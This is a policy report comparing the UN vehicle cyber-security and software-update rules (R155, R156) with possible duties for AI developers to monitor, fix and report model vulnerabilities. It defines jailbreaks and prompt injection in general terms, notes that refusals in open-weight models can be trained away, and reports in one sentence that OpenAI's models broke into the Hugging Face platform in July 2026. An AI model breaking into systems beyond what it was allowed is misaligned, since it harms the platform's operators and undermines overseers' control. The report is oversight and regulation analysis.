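# Vehicle vulnerability monitoring rules as a template for overseeing deployed AI models

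## Vehicle approval, software flaws and AI models: the basics

UN Regulation No. 155 (R155) is an international rule on the cyber security of road vehicles. Where it applies, manufacturers may sell a new vehicle design only after showing a public authority that they can find, rank, fix and report security weaknesses for as long as vehicles of that design stay in use. A companion rule, UN Regulation No. 156 (R156), covers how manufacturers prepare, record and deliver software updates. Both rules date from 2020 and began to apply to manufacturers selling in the European Union in July 2022.

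AI developers face a similar problem. After they release a product, users and researchers discover ways to make it misbehave, and the developers have to decide which discoveries matter and what to do about them. Anyone drafting or judging a legal duty to do this work can study vehicle law, which is already in operation and has disputes of its own. How much of it carries over depends on how vehicle approval works and on how flaws in AI models differ from flaws in car software.

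### Approval before sale, or certification by the maker

Type approval is an authority's decision, made before sale, that a vehicle design meets the rules. The manufacturer may then sell every vehicle it builds to that design. R155 and R156 rest on the revised version of a 1958 treaty, the 1958 Agreement (United Nations, 2016). Each country that grants approvals under the treaty names an approval authority, which is responsible for the whole procedure and may appoint technical services to test and inspect on its behalf. After approval, the manufacturer certifies that each vehicle it puts on the market is identical to the approved one.

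Countries that apply a given UN regulation must accept each other's approvals under it "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". A manufacturer can therefore have a design approved by one authority and sell it in every country that applies the regulation. This avoids much repeated testing, but each country also depends on the diligence of authorities it does not control.

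Under the treaty, a country that finds non-conforming vehicles on its roads informs the authority that approved them, and that authority must ensure that the manufacturer corrects the fault. If the vehicles breach a technical requirement, the deadline is three months, which can be extended by up to three more if no other country objects. If the fault is still not corrected, the authority must withdraw the approval, temporarily or permanently. In the meantime, other countries may ban the sale and use of the affected vehicles on their territory.

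The United States has no type approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, does not certify vehicles, according to its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026). Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the federal safety standards and must use "reasonable care" in doing so. Most of the control comes after certification. A manufacturer that discovers a safety-related defect, or a failure to meet a standard, must notify NHTSA, owners and dealers, and provide a remedy, a procedure known as a recall. Failing to give notice can cost up to $27,168 per violation.

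NHTSA has issued best practices for cyber security, most recently in 2022, but *Navigating the road to automotive cybersecurity compliance* (Oberti, Abrate and colleagues, 2024) describes them as non-binding. A software flaw in an American car therefore becomes a legal matter mainly when it amounts to a safety defect, as in the 2015 Jeep recall.

The choice between these systems matters for AI because it determines when an authority has leverage. Type approval lets the authority withhold approval before anyone is exposed to the product, but it delays release. With self-certification, manufacturers can release products immediately, and the authority has to discover failures in products already in use.

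### How R155 and R156 came about, and where they apply

Cars became targets for hackers as they turned into networked computers. By 2020 a single car could contain about 100 million lines of code and up to 150 electronic control units, the small computers that run functions such as braking and locking, according to the UN announcement carried in Forensic's *UN Regulations on Cybersecurity Pave Way for Connected Vehicles*. Phone apps, remote diagnostics and navigation services connected that code to the outside world. *Connected and Exposed* (Hegyi and Erdődi, 2025) describes two attacks from 2015. One team took control of a Jeep Cherokee from more than a mile away, and another, at UC San Diego, used text messages to work the brakes of a Corvette through a plug-in device of a kind that insurers use. A design could pass every brake and crash test and still become dangerous years later because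 somebody had discovered a flaw in it. An approval based only on the vehicle's condition on the day of the test could not address flaws discovered later.

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum for vehicle rules, adopted both regulations on 24 June 2020, with entry into force in January 2021, according to Inside Global Tech (2020). Each country or bloc sets its own date for when manufacturers must comply. The EU dates are listed in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency. R155 has applied to new types of cars, vans, trucks and buses since 6 July 2022 and to existing types since 7 July 2024, with later dates for vehicles built in small series. R156 has applied since July 2022 to new types whose manufacturers use updates to change approved characteristics after registration, and since July 2024 to new types generally.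 Great Britain added both regulations to its domestic scheme in November 2025, and the agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025) gives 1 June 2026 as the first mandatory date. Japan announced in 2020 that it would adopt them, according to Maéva EB's *UN Regulations on Cybersecurity and Software Updates for Connected Vehicles*.

The current text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles, trailers, motorcycles and other light vehicles if they have at least one electronic control unit. In 2020, R155 covered light four-wheelers only if they had automated driving at level 3 or above, meaning the vehicle drives itself under certain conditions. Some official guidance still gives that older, narrower scope. R156 also includes agricultural vehicles, but it applies only to vehicles whose software can be updated.

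R155 groups vehicles into one type if they share the manufacturer's designation and the essential aspects of their electronic architecture and external interfaces. The definition does not mention the software version, so one approved type may run many successive versions. This is why vehicle law needs separate rules on updates. The question of how to regulate updates would be more pressing for an AI developer who releases a new version of a model under the same name every few weeks.

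Three other large markets have put comparable rules into their own national law or are preparing to:

- China's own standards, GB 44495-2024 for cyber security and GB 44496-2024 for software updates, took effect on 1 January 2026. SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity* traces them to the UN regulations but warns European manufacturers of possible technical differences. The cyber security standard also became part of China's compulsory product certification through a decision that IGARR's *China* (2025) reports.
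- South Korea's requirements apply to new vehicle types since August 2025 and will extend to existing types from August 2027, according to The Korea Herald (2026).
- India's transport ministry published draft rules in June 2026 that would make cyber security and update management mandatory for the first time, as Abidi (2026), in *India Drafts Mandatory Cybersecurity, Software-Update Rules for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, reported. The draft sets deadlines between October 2026 and October 2029, according to AutoTechInsight's *India proposes mandatory vehicle cybersecurity and software update rules*.

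South Korea's Motor Vehicle Management Act (Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport, 2024) keeps self-certification for vehicles but also requires certification of the manufacturer's security management system, and it sets rules for revoking that certificate and reporting attacks. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) confirms that the certification duty follows R155 and applies to importers as well as domestic manufacturers. An authority can evidently audit how a company handles vulnerabilities without approving each of its products before sale. A legislature that finds pre-release approval of AI models too slow or too contentious could still adopt this kind of audit.

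### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

R155 defines a vulnerability as "a weakness of an asset or mitigation" that a threat can exploit, so the term covers flaws in protective measures as well as in the assets they protect. An exploit is a working method for taking advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability or at least blocks access to it.

In the Corvette attack, the vulnerability was in the plug-in device, which passed commands from text messages into the car's internal network. The exploit was the set of messages the researchers wrote to work the brakes. A patch might be new software that makes the device accept messages only from an authenticated sender. Blocking only the researchers' messages would have been a much weaker remedy, because one vulnerability usually allows many exploits and another attacker could have written different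 messages.

Some vulnerabilities are not programming errors. R155's annex lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including software bugs, employees who abuse their access to the manufacturer's servers, encryption keys too short for their period of use, and attackers who trick owners into loading malicious software.

A patch helps only once it is installed in the vehicle. Traditionally, the manufacturer writes to owners, who bring their cars to a workshop where a technician installs the new software. With an over-the-air update, the car receives the software wirelessly, without a workshop visit. Hegyi and Erdődi note that manufacturers now deliver patches this way even to critical vehicle systems. But every car in the fleet, meaning all the vehicles of one type in use, still carries its own copy of the software. Some owners delay and some cars are out of network range, so old and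 new versions are both in use for a time.

Remote updates also create risks. The annex to R155 lists forged updates, stolen signing keys (the secrets used to prove that software is genuine) and attacks that block legitimate updates. Genuine updates can also do harm. SESEC mentions cases in which drivers lost control of their vehicles and links them to improper upgrade procedures.

### How an AI model is made and served

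A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights or parameters. In the first stage of training, a program runs enormous amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. In later stages, the program adjusts them to make the model more likely to give answers that human or automated graders rate highly, including refusals of dangerous requests. Developers choose the data and the grading, but they do not write the model's responses to particular questions into the weights by hand.

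Users rarely interact with the weights alone. For each request, software on the server assembles a text for the model to process. This text usually starts with the system prompt, which gives standing instructions about the product and its limits, followed by the user's message and any documents or web pages the task involves. Many developers also add filters, often smaller models trained to recognise dangerous requests or answers, which can block a request before it reaches the main model or an answer before it reaches the user. A developer can rewrite the system prompt or tighten a filter without changing the weights, and this is generally much quicker than retraining the model.

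A vulnerability in an AI model is a repeatable way to make it do what its developer meant to prevent. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what its safeguards should block. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. R155's definition of a vulnerability includes weaknesses in mitigations, so a hole in a filter would count as well as a weakness in the model.

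Developers release models in two main ways, which differ in what the developer can do about a vulnerability later. A hosted model runs on servers its developer controls, and users reach it over a network. The developer can change it for everyone at once and, subject to privacy limits, can monitor how people use it. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. Users can leave out the original system prompt and filters, and can often remove the model's refusals with modest further training. The developer can publish an improved version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

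A vehicle fleet falls somewhere between the two. Its copies of the software are spread over many owners, as with open weights, but the manufacturer often keeps a connection to each car and owners rarely rewrite the code. A single R155-style rule for all AI models would therefore be close to impossible to meet for open-weight models, but easier to meet for the other kind than it is for cars.

### Code and learned parameters

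The comparison depends mainly on where the flaw is. In a car, it is usually in identifiable code. An engineer can find the missing check, add it, and rerun the attack to confirm that it fails. The manufacturer can then work out which vehicles still have the old version.

A model's weakness is usually spread through its learned parameters. If a jailbreak succeeds because it disguises a dangerous request as fiction, there is no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can train the model on similar attacks, but this changes many weights, may leave a reworded attack working, and may make the model refuse harmless requests that it used to answer. Adding a filter leaves the underlying weakness in place. A model can also respond differently to the same input, so an attack may work only some of the time. After a fix, a developer can usually report only a residual success rate, the share of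 attacks that still get through, and that figure depends heavily on which attacks the testers tried.

Ordinary software bugs and weaknesses in a model's learned weights occur in both industries. Hegyi and Erdődi recount a 2020 demonstration in which small stickers on a road sign led a Tesla to accelerate to 85 mph in a 35 mph zone. That weakness was in how the system interpreted images, a task that carmakers commonly give to learned models. The servers behind a hosted AI model run ordinary software, and a bug that shows one customer another's conversations needs an ordinary patch. A duty for AI developers would have to cover both kinds of flaw, and for weaknesses in the weights it could not simply treat a vulnerability as either open or closed.

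### The steps of the duty

Taken together, the vehicle rules divide the work into eight steps, each of which raises its own questions for AI models:

1. Certify: an authority audits the manufacturer's processes for handling cyber risk.
2. Control updates: the manufacturer establishes which software changes need a new assessment.
3. Monitor: it watches for attacks and new vulnerabilities in vehicles already on the road.
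4. Rank: it decides which of them require action.
5. Fix: it deals with those within a reasonable time.
6. Report: it tells the authority what it has found and done, and the authority checks the account. AI incident laws already cover part of this ground.
7. Assign responsibility: the rules and contracts settle what suppliers, modifiers and operators must do.
8. End: the duty stops at some point, which under R155 comes only when the last vehicle of the type is out of use.

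## Certifying the manufacturer's security process

Under R155, an approval authority first audits the manufacturer's security management system, meaning its processes for handling cyber risk, and issues a certificate if they are adequate. The manufacturer needs a valid certificate each time it applies for approval of a vehicle type. Later duties, such as monitoring and repair, also depend on the certificate, because a manufacturer that neglects them can lose it.

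### One certificate for the company, one approval for each type

Most vehicle rules prescribe a test and a pass mark, such as a maximum stopping distance. Under R155, authorities instead assess whether the manufacturer can keep up with new threats, and they test the vehicle to check the results. Flix, Luján and Elpuente (2022), of the Spanish technical service IDIADA, conclude in *Cyber Security regulation* that inspectors need more experience of auditing than of testing. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency reads the documents and interviews people involved in the processes.

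To obtain the certificate, a manufacturer submits a description of its system and a signed declaration that it has the processes and will maintain them. The certificate lasts at most three years (paragraph 6.7 of R155). The authority may check at any time whether the manufacturer still meets the requirements, and must withdraw the certificate if it does not (6.8). The manufacturer must tell the authority about changes that affect the certificate, and the authority decides whether new checks are needed.

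At the level of the vehicle type, the manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" (7.3.3). It has to cover the vehicle's components, the way they interact, and the outside systems they connect to. It must also consider every threat in Part A of Annex 5, a list with thirty numbered headings in seven groups:

- back-end servers
- communication channels
- update procedures
- human error
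- external connections
- the vehicle's data and code
- weaknesses that remain if the manufacturer does not harden the design, such as poor encryption

Parts B and C match these threats with mitigations, most of which are very general. For example, one entry covers devices plugged into the diagnostic port, which is how researchers reached the Corvette's brakes in 2015. The mitigation for it is "Security controls shall be applied to external interfaces". The manufacturer chooses the controls and has to justify them to the authority.

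The authority or its technical service then checks the documents and tests a vehicle of the type (5.1.2), alone or with the manufacturer. It tests a sample of the security measures, concentrating on the risks the assessment rated high, though it may cover other risks too. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer left a listed threat out of its assessment, failed to put proportionate mitigations in place, or tested too little, or if it received too little information to judge.

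A similar list would be easy to write for AI models, and might include jailbreaks, prompt injection, theft of the weights and tampering with training data. The entries could be as general as those in Annex 5 and still be useful, because a developer that had ignored one would have no excuse.

At present, one authority can issue the certificate and another the type approval. In September 2026 a UN working party adopted a British proposal to require the same authority to issue both, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026). The aim is to have a single authority assess the company and the vehicle as a whole, according to a May draft summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026). Industry associations pointed to practical difficulties, and the final vote is due in March 2027. Legislators who plan to have one body audit AI developers and another evaluate their models could likewise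 end up with no authority that assesses the developer and its models as a whole.

### The eight processes and an Italian audit

R155 requires the security management system to include eight processes (7.2.2.2). It specifies little about how good they have to be, so each authority needs its own criteria. *Methods and criteria* (Italy's Ministry of Sustainable Infrastructure and Mobility, 2022) lists findings that should make an auditor treat a requirement as unmet. The table gives one example for each process.

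| Process in R155 | A finding that counts as failure in Italy |
|---|---|
| (a) Managing cyber security within the company | Staff often bypass the processes to meet business goals |
| (b) Identifying risks to vehicle types | The company does this once and never returns to it |
| (c) Assessing, categorising and treating those risks | It picks measures from a catalogue without asking what they contribute |
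| (d) Verifying that it manages the risks appropriately | Risks sit on a register for long periods, waiting for a senior decision |
| (e) Testing the security of a vehicle type | The company assumes a type is secure because no problems are known |
| (f) Keeping the risk assessment current | No process requires an update |
| (g) Monitoring for attacks, threats and vulnerabilities, responding to them, and checking that existing measures still work | Nobody on the staff does the monitoring |
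| (h) Providing data for the analysis of attacks | The guidelines give no such finding, only examples of suitable evidence |

An auditor could use nearly all of this table at an AI company by replacing "vehicle type" with "model". To make these findings, an auditor has to check whether staff follow the processes and whether anyone acts on the results, not only whether a document exists.

The Italian audit is fairly short. A commission of two or three people spends up to six days reviewing documents, up to five preparing and up to five at the manufacturer's premises, where it can see confidential material that the company will not send out. The report, the notification and the certificate take up to five more days. With the staffing set by the guidelines for each step, the whole audit takes at most about 50 working days of staff time.

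The commission scores each of the fourteen items on its checklist 2, 1 or 0. A manufacturer fails if it scores 0 on any item or averages below 1.4. If it averages at least 1.4 but below 1.7, it must make corrections and undergo one further audit. An average of 1.7 or more is a pass. A manufacturer can therefore pass with a score of 1 on as many as four items, including monitoring. A regulator that regards monitoring as the core of the duty would want a separate pass mark for it.

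After issuing the certificate, the Italian ministry audits the manufacturer at least every twelve months. R155 permits such checks but does not require them. An AI developer's methods may change completely within three years, so it would probably need an audit at least once a year.

Approving a vehicle type in Italy takes up to 17 more days, including three on site and two for tests. The technical service chooses some of the physical tests done during the vehicle's development and repeats them under its own supervision, normally with help from outside experts. The average score must also reach 1.7 here, but a lower score cannot lead to a conditional result.

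These limits apply only to the authority's own work. Flix and colleagues advise manufacturers to contact the technical service months before the company audit, because finding a flaw in the development process just before production can force expensive changes to the vehicle's architecture.

### What a manufacturer can lose

A manufacturer cannot obtain approval for a new vehicle type without the certificate. If the certificate expires or the authority withdraws it, R155 treats this as a modification of every type approval to which the security management system was relevant (6.11). The authority must then reconsider those approvals and may withdraw them if the manufacturer no longer meets the conditions. A company with one such system for its whole range could in theory lose the right to sell any new car in the countries that apply R155.

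However, withdrawal of the certificate is not automatic. Under the text, the consequences "may include" withdrawal, and an authority would hesitate to halt production at a large employer. It is unclear whether any authority has ever withdrawn a certificate.

The clearest evidence of R155's force comes from the months before July 2024, when the EU extended the rule to existing types. Several manufacturers stopped selling older models in Europe rather than adapt them. Sources disagree about which models belong on the list:

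- Porsche stopped European sales of the petrol Macan and the 718 Boxster and Cayman. Redeveloping the electrical architecture would have cost too much and taken too long, according to the company's explanation in BusinessLIVE (2024).
- Volkswagen dropped the Up, a small car, and the T6.1 van. The head of the brand said that the Up would have needed a completely new electronic architecture, as Kaufmann (2024), in *New EU cybersecurity rules push carmakers to shun old models*, reported. For the van, the company did not want to invest in a platform that it was about to replace.
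- Audi ended the TT and the R8. S&P Global Mobility, an automotive research firm, attributed both decisions to R155 in July 2024. Audi denied any connection, according to All About Industries' *New EU rules make popular cars disappear*, and said that the models had reached the end of their life cycle.
- Renault and Mercedes-Benz gave the same explanation for ending the Zoe and the Smart EQ Fortwo.

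S&P Global Mobility also estimated that adapting an older design can easily cost more than $1 million, even for a car in the smallest class, with few electronic features. The firm concluded that withdrawal made sense for models that sold in small numbers or were near the end of production. Manufacturers could not withdraw high-volume platforms and would have to pay for the changes.

R155 did give older designs some relief. For types first approved before July 2024, a manufacturer could show that it had not been able to develop the vehicle under a certified system but had still considered cyber security adequately. It could also replace technically unfeasible mitigations with others. Several manufacturers gave up anyway, which suggests that the requirement to obtain approval has force. These cases provide much less evidence about the duties that follow approval, because each company made a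 commercial decision before a known deadline and no authority had to punish anyone for poor monitoring.

The effect was also limited to the jurisdiction where the rules applied, as Porsche kept building the petrol models for export. An AI developer could likewise withhold a model from one jurisdiction and offer it elsewhere. For a hosted model, this would require little more than blocking users in the excluded jurisdiction.

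### Certified processes and insecure cars

A certificate shows that a company has processes for finding and treating risks, but its cars may still be insecure, and critics doubt that R155 does enough to check. *Tempting the Fate of the furious* (2022), a legal and technical analysis of the rule, warns of costly box-ticking. The manufacturer identifies the risks, designs the mitigations and documents both, and the authority has to test only whether the documented measures are present. A manufacturer that knows of a vulnerability it cannot yet fix has a reason to leave it out of the documentation. The article recommends that authorities test each vehicle type much more comprehensively.

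David Brumley, a professor of offensive cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, described a similar problem in Help Net Security's *Connected cars are racing ahead, but security is stuck in neutral*. He said that manufacturers reduce R155 to "a report that's written, not action". His example was Audi, which shipped cars until at least 2024 with an image-processing library that had well-known vulnerabilities and no longer had a maintainer. Brumley also runs a security company, Mayhem, which gives him a commercial interest in stricter testing.

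Independent testers have found many flaws in connected cars. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) collected 649 verified vulnerabilities in 48 models, an average of more than 13 per model. Not every connected car sold worldwide needs R155 approval, so this figure alone cannot show that the approval process fails. *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (2025) showed in experiments that Teslas would connect to a fake mobile phone mast and that attackers could capture the identity number of the car's SIM card. It argues that these weaknesses raise concerns under R155's requirements for vehicle types.

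The tests on each vehicle type answer part of the criticism, because they can expose defences that exist only on paper or fail in the actual car. R155 also allows an authority to test beyond the high-rated risks, and to refuse approval if the manufacturer has not given it enough information. But if a technical service mainly repeats the manufacturer's own tests, as in Italy, it is unlikely to find a vulnerability that the manufacturer has missed or concealed. The weakness is at least as much in how authorities use their powers as in the regulation itself.

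AI regulators could do better here fairly easily. The Tesla study notes that outside researchers often have little control over a car's mobile connection, which makes independent testing hard. But anyone with an account can attack a hosted model, and a regulator could hire several teams to do so at once. An AI rule could therefore require adversarial tests that the developer has not designed or seen in advance. The regulator would also have to decide what rate of successful attacks to accept.

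### Safety frameworks, model reports and safety cases

The closest AI equivalent of a security management system is a safety framework, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published. These documents describe which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, what level of capability triggers stronger safeguards, and who decides on release. They began as voluntary commitments that each company wrote and could revise. They also concentrate on catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, whereas R155 covers risks ranging from brake failure to leaked address books.

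The EU has come closest to R155's two levels. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a Safety and Security chapter for developers of the most advanced models. Developers that sign it agree to write a framework covering the company's processes and a separate report on each model. They send both to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for supervising such models, and the model report is normally due before release. They also agree to have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the duties in the Act itself include measures against cybersecurity risks, harmful manipulation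 and loss of human control.

No authority has to approve the framework or the report before the developer releases the model, but the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that the AI Office can demand documents, order corrective measures and have a model taken off the market.

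California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish such a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require an independent audit. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

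OpenAI added a third instrument in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which introduced safety cases, or evidence-based arguments that a model is safe. It also required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. A safety case resembles the file a car manufacturer submits for a vehicle type, and the Italian guidelines suggest that manufacturers use standards for "claims, arguments and evidence" to justify their designs. But a car manufacturer must satisfy an authority before it can sell, while neither EU nor Californian law makes a model's release depend on an outsider accepting the developer's argument.

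| Instrument | Checks by outsiders | What failure can cost |
|---|---|---|
| R155 certificate and type approval | An authority audits the company and tests each type | The certificate, the approvals and the sale of new vehicles |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The AI Office may inspect; under the Code, outside evaluators test most new models | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or removal of the model |
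| California's SB 53 | None required; the developer discloses what outside evaluation took place | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Company frameworks and safety cases | Those the company invites | No direct legal penalty, unless a law such as SB 53 makes the commitments binding |

### Leverage without approval before release

R155's process audit could carry over to AI, but it might lack force because AI developers need no approval before release. California's law has this weakness. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that the framework duty covers, and the state must first discover the violation and go to court, whereas R155 puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer.

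The EU's position is stronger. A fine of 3% of turnover would hurt any developer, and an order to remove a model resembles the loss of a type approval. But it is still up to the regulator to act. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Regulators may also hear about problems late. Gao reported that after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

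Staff numbers are less of an obstacle to process audits than to model evaluations. At Italian rates, a team of 36 could audit every major AI developer each year, even if AI audits took several times as long. Approving each model would be harder, because seventeen days per approval is a small delay for a car that stays in production for years but a considerable one for a developer that releases a new version every few weeks.

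A legislature could also give the company's certificate force by forbidding developers above a certain size to release new frontier models without a valid one. Individual releases would not need prior approval. South Korea set a precedent by certifying manufacturers' processes while letting them self-certify their vehicles.

Such a rule would amount to a licence for AI developers, an idea that has been controversial for years. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues considered licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, since they did not expect self-regulation to be enough. Jeremy Howard opposed licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), arguing that it would concentrate power in a few companies and that governments should regulate harmful uses instead of models. The vehicle evidence gives his objection some support, because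 compliance costs are hardest to bear for products with small sales. Small AI developers would face the same problem unless the rule exempted them.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell compared frontier AI with products that need approval before sale, such as medicines. They found a poor fit in several respects, including that the product is hard to define and its possible harms are deeply uncertain. Defining the product is a much greater problem for approving models than for certifying companies, because a regulator can identify OpenAI or Google without deciding whether last week's version of a model is a new product.

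The general argument is much older than AI. *Tempting the Fate of the furious* recounts how the engineer Sir John Rennie told a British parliamentary committee in 1843 that he opposed compulsory inspection of steam boilers. He argued that liability and public inquests already gave manufacturers enough reason to be careful, and that certificates would give passengers a false sense of security. France, meanwhile, had introduced state certification backed by criminal penalties. People at the time thought travel on the Seine was much safer than on the Mississippi, although according to the article the effect is hard to quantify.

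Liability depends on tracing an injury to its cause and on the company surviving to pay for it. Both were usually possible after a boiler explosion. They would be much less certain if an attacker had used a jailbroken model months before the attack, which strengthens the case for checking developers in advance.

Even a strict licence would mainly affect future products. When a manufacturer loses its approval, its cars already on the road stay there, just as published weights stay in circulation when a developer loses its certificate. A regulator could order a hosted model offline at once, but businesses that had built their services on it would bear much of the cost, so the regulator might be as reluctant to do this as a vehicle authority would be to stop a production line.

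## Deciding which updates need a new assessment

One approved vehicle type may run many successive software versions, so vehicle law relies on documents that record what the authority approved. The manufacturer must compare every update with those documents and take any update that affects the approval back to the authority.

### What reopens an approval

Under R155, approval is based on a documentation package that describes the systems relevant to cyber security, the outcome of the risk assessment, the mitigations, and the tests and their results. The authority or its technical service must keep the package available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends.

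Paragraph 8 of R155 requires the manufacturer to notify the authority of every modification that affects the vehicle type's technical cyber security performance or the required documentation. In the text published by UNECE, the authority can then either accept that the modified type still complies with the existing approval, or carry out a further assessment and, where relevant, require a new test report. If it extends the approval, it gives the extension a serial number and informs the other countries that apply the regulation.

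R155 does not explain how to tell whether a particular software update affects performance or documentation. The procedure for that is in R156.

### The decision path in R156

R156 counts a change to configuration parameters as a software update, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the procedure by changing a setting and leaving the code alone. The English text in Glama's *un-r156.json*, a copy of the original regulation, requires the manufacturer to have processes for answering three questions about each update and recording the answers:

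1. Does the update affect any type-approved system, including the parameters that define the system or that the authority used to approve it (7.1.1.8)?
2. Does it add, alter or enable functions that were absent or switched off at approval, or change other functions or parameters defined in legislation (7.1.1.9)? Here the manufacturer must consider whether entries in the information package need to change, whether the test results still cover the modified vehicle, and whether a changed function affects the type approval.
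3. Does it affect any other system needed for safe and continued operation, or change what the vehicle could do when it was registered (7.1.1.10)?

An updated vehicle is compared with the vehicle as approved or as registered. If a manufacturer compared only successive versions, it could end up with a different steering system after ten small updates that each looked harmless, and never have to report the change.

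For every update, the manufacturer must also keep documentation (7.1.2.5) that describes:

- the purpose of the update
- the systems or functions it may affect
- which of these are type approved
- whether it affects compliance with the requirements for those systems
- whether it affects any approval parameter
- whether the manufacturer sought approval for it
- how and under what conditions the vehicle can install it
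- confirmation that installation will be safe and secure
- confirmation that the update has passed verification and validation

Other records cover the configuration before and after the update and the vehicles it is meant for.

The manufacturer answers all these questions itself, and it has an interest in concluding that an update needs no approval. R156 therefore requires the authority or its technical service to check the manufacturer's decisions periodically, especially decisions not to notify an update. The checks may use sampling, according to paragraph 9.1.3 in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021). This is probably the most useful provision in R156 for anyone drafting an AI rule, because the authority doesn't have to review routine updates in advance, but the manufacturer must still be able to defend its decisions later.

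### A steering update and its identification number

The documents are of little use if nobody can tell which software a particular car is running. R156 therefore uses an RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN), where X is the number of another UN regulation. For example, the identification number for approved steering software is the R79SWIN, because UN Regulation No. 79 covers steering.

An RXSWIN differs from an ordinary version number because the manufacturer has to change it only when a modification leads to an extension of the approval or to a new one. Each RXSWIN has an auditable register that lists the exact software versions it covers, with checksums or similar data for detecting alterations.

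Suppose a manufacturer wants cars already on the road to steer back more firmly when they drift out of their lane. The update needs an extension because steering is an approved system, the information package describes the old behaviour, and the earlier tests measured it. *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System* (Zastrow, 2021) uses a steering update to show the steps that follow. Zastrow worked for the carmaker Stellantis and chaired the technical committee of OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers.

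1. The manufacturer prepares a new information document, in which R79SWIN 0023 becomes R79SWIN 0024.
2. The authority extends the steering approval from "00322 Ext 00" to "00322 Ext 01".
3. The manufacturer notifies approval authorities that it may install the software with number 0024 in vehicles after registration.
4. Owners learn that the update is available, and the car installs it through a secured process. Some countries may also need to amend the registration certificate.
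5. At a periodic roadworthiness inspection, an inspector can check whether the car's software is authorised.

If the manufacturer instead fixed an error in how the steering unit stores fault codes, without affecting any approved characteristic, the number would stay at 0023. The manufacturer would record the new version and its checksum in the register, and the authority might see them only if it sampled that decision.

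The inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. A manufacturer that does not store the number in the vehicle must declare to the authority which software versions belong to which approvals, and those versions must be readable through the same port. In both cases, the manufacturer must protect the information against unauthorised changes.

### Amendments still under way

In the original R156, the identification number (RXSWIN) was optional. The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a revision, the 01 series of amendments, in November 2025 by 42 votes to none. No country objected in the next six months, and the amendments became binding on 4 June 2026 for the countries that apply R156, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). The new series makes it mandatory to record RXSWIN details, according to the working group's mandate on GlobalAutoRegs.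 A paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* interprets this as requiring a number for every approval that the manufacturer assesses during an update, unless it plans no updates for that system.

The regulations for steering, braking and other systems now need matching provisions. OICA warned in September 2026 that this would mean amending more than 100 UN regulations and doubted that this was feasible, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 51, 64, 138, 141, 142* (2026). In February, OICA had questioned the benefit of adding the number to each regulation, and France had confirmed that there was no specific deadline, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). In 2021, Zastrow had listed the same task as an open point.

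Vehicles of the same type gradually diverge, which is a harder problem. A car registered in 2025 may have older hardware than one built in 2028, and it may have been approved under an earlier version of the steering rules. A single current software version cannot suit both. Proposal GRVA-25-30, from May 2026, would let manufacturers apply for new approvals that separate software for registered vehicles from software for new ones. It covers thirteen regulations, including R155 and R156.

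The later formal version, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026), limits this option to cases where the approval rules change or the hardware changes during series production. Authorities would avoid repeating tests where possible. Production would not count as definitively discontinued while the manufacturer still intended to seek extensions for updates to registered vehicles. The working party discussed the proposal in September 2026 but postponed it to its next session, along with further amendments.

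AI developers have a similar problem when they keep an older model available to business customers after releasing its successor. A fix that works on the new model may fail on the old one or damage it, so a rule should allow separate assessments from the start. Vehicle regulators are having to add that option to a system that has been in force for more than five years.

### What can change under one model name

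A developer can alter a hosted model in at least five ways without giving it a new name:

- **Weights.** Further training can change how the model responds to almost any request, including requests that have nothing to do with the purpose of the training.
- **System prompt.** A new sentence in the standing instructions can change the model's tone, or what it refuses, for every user at once.
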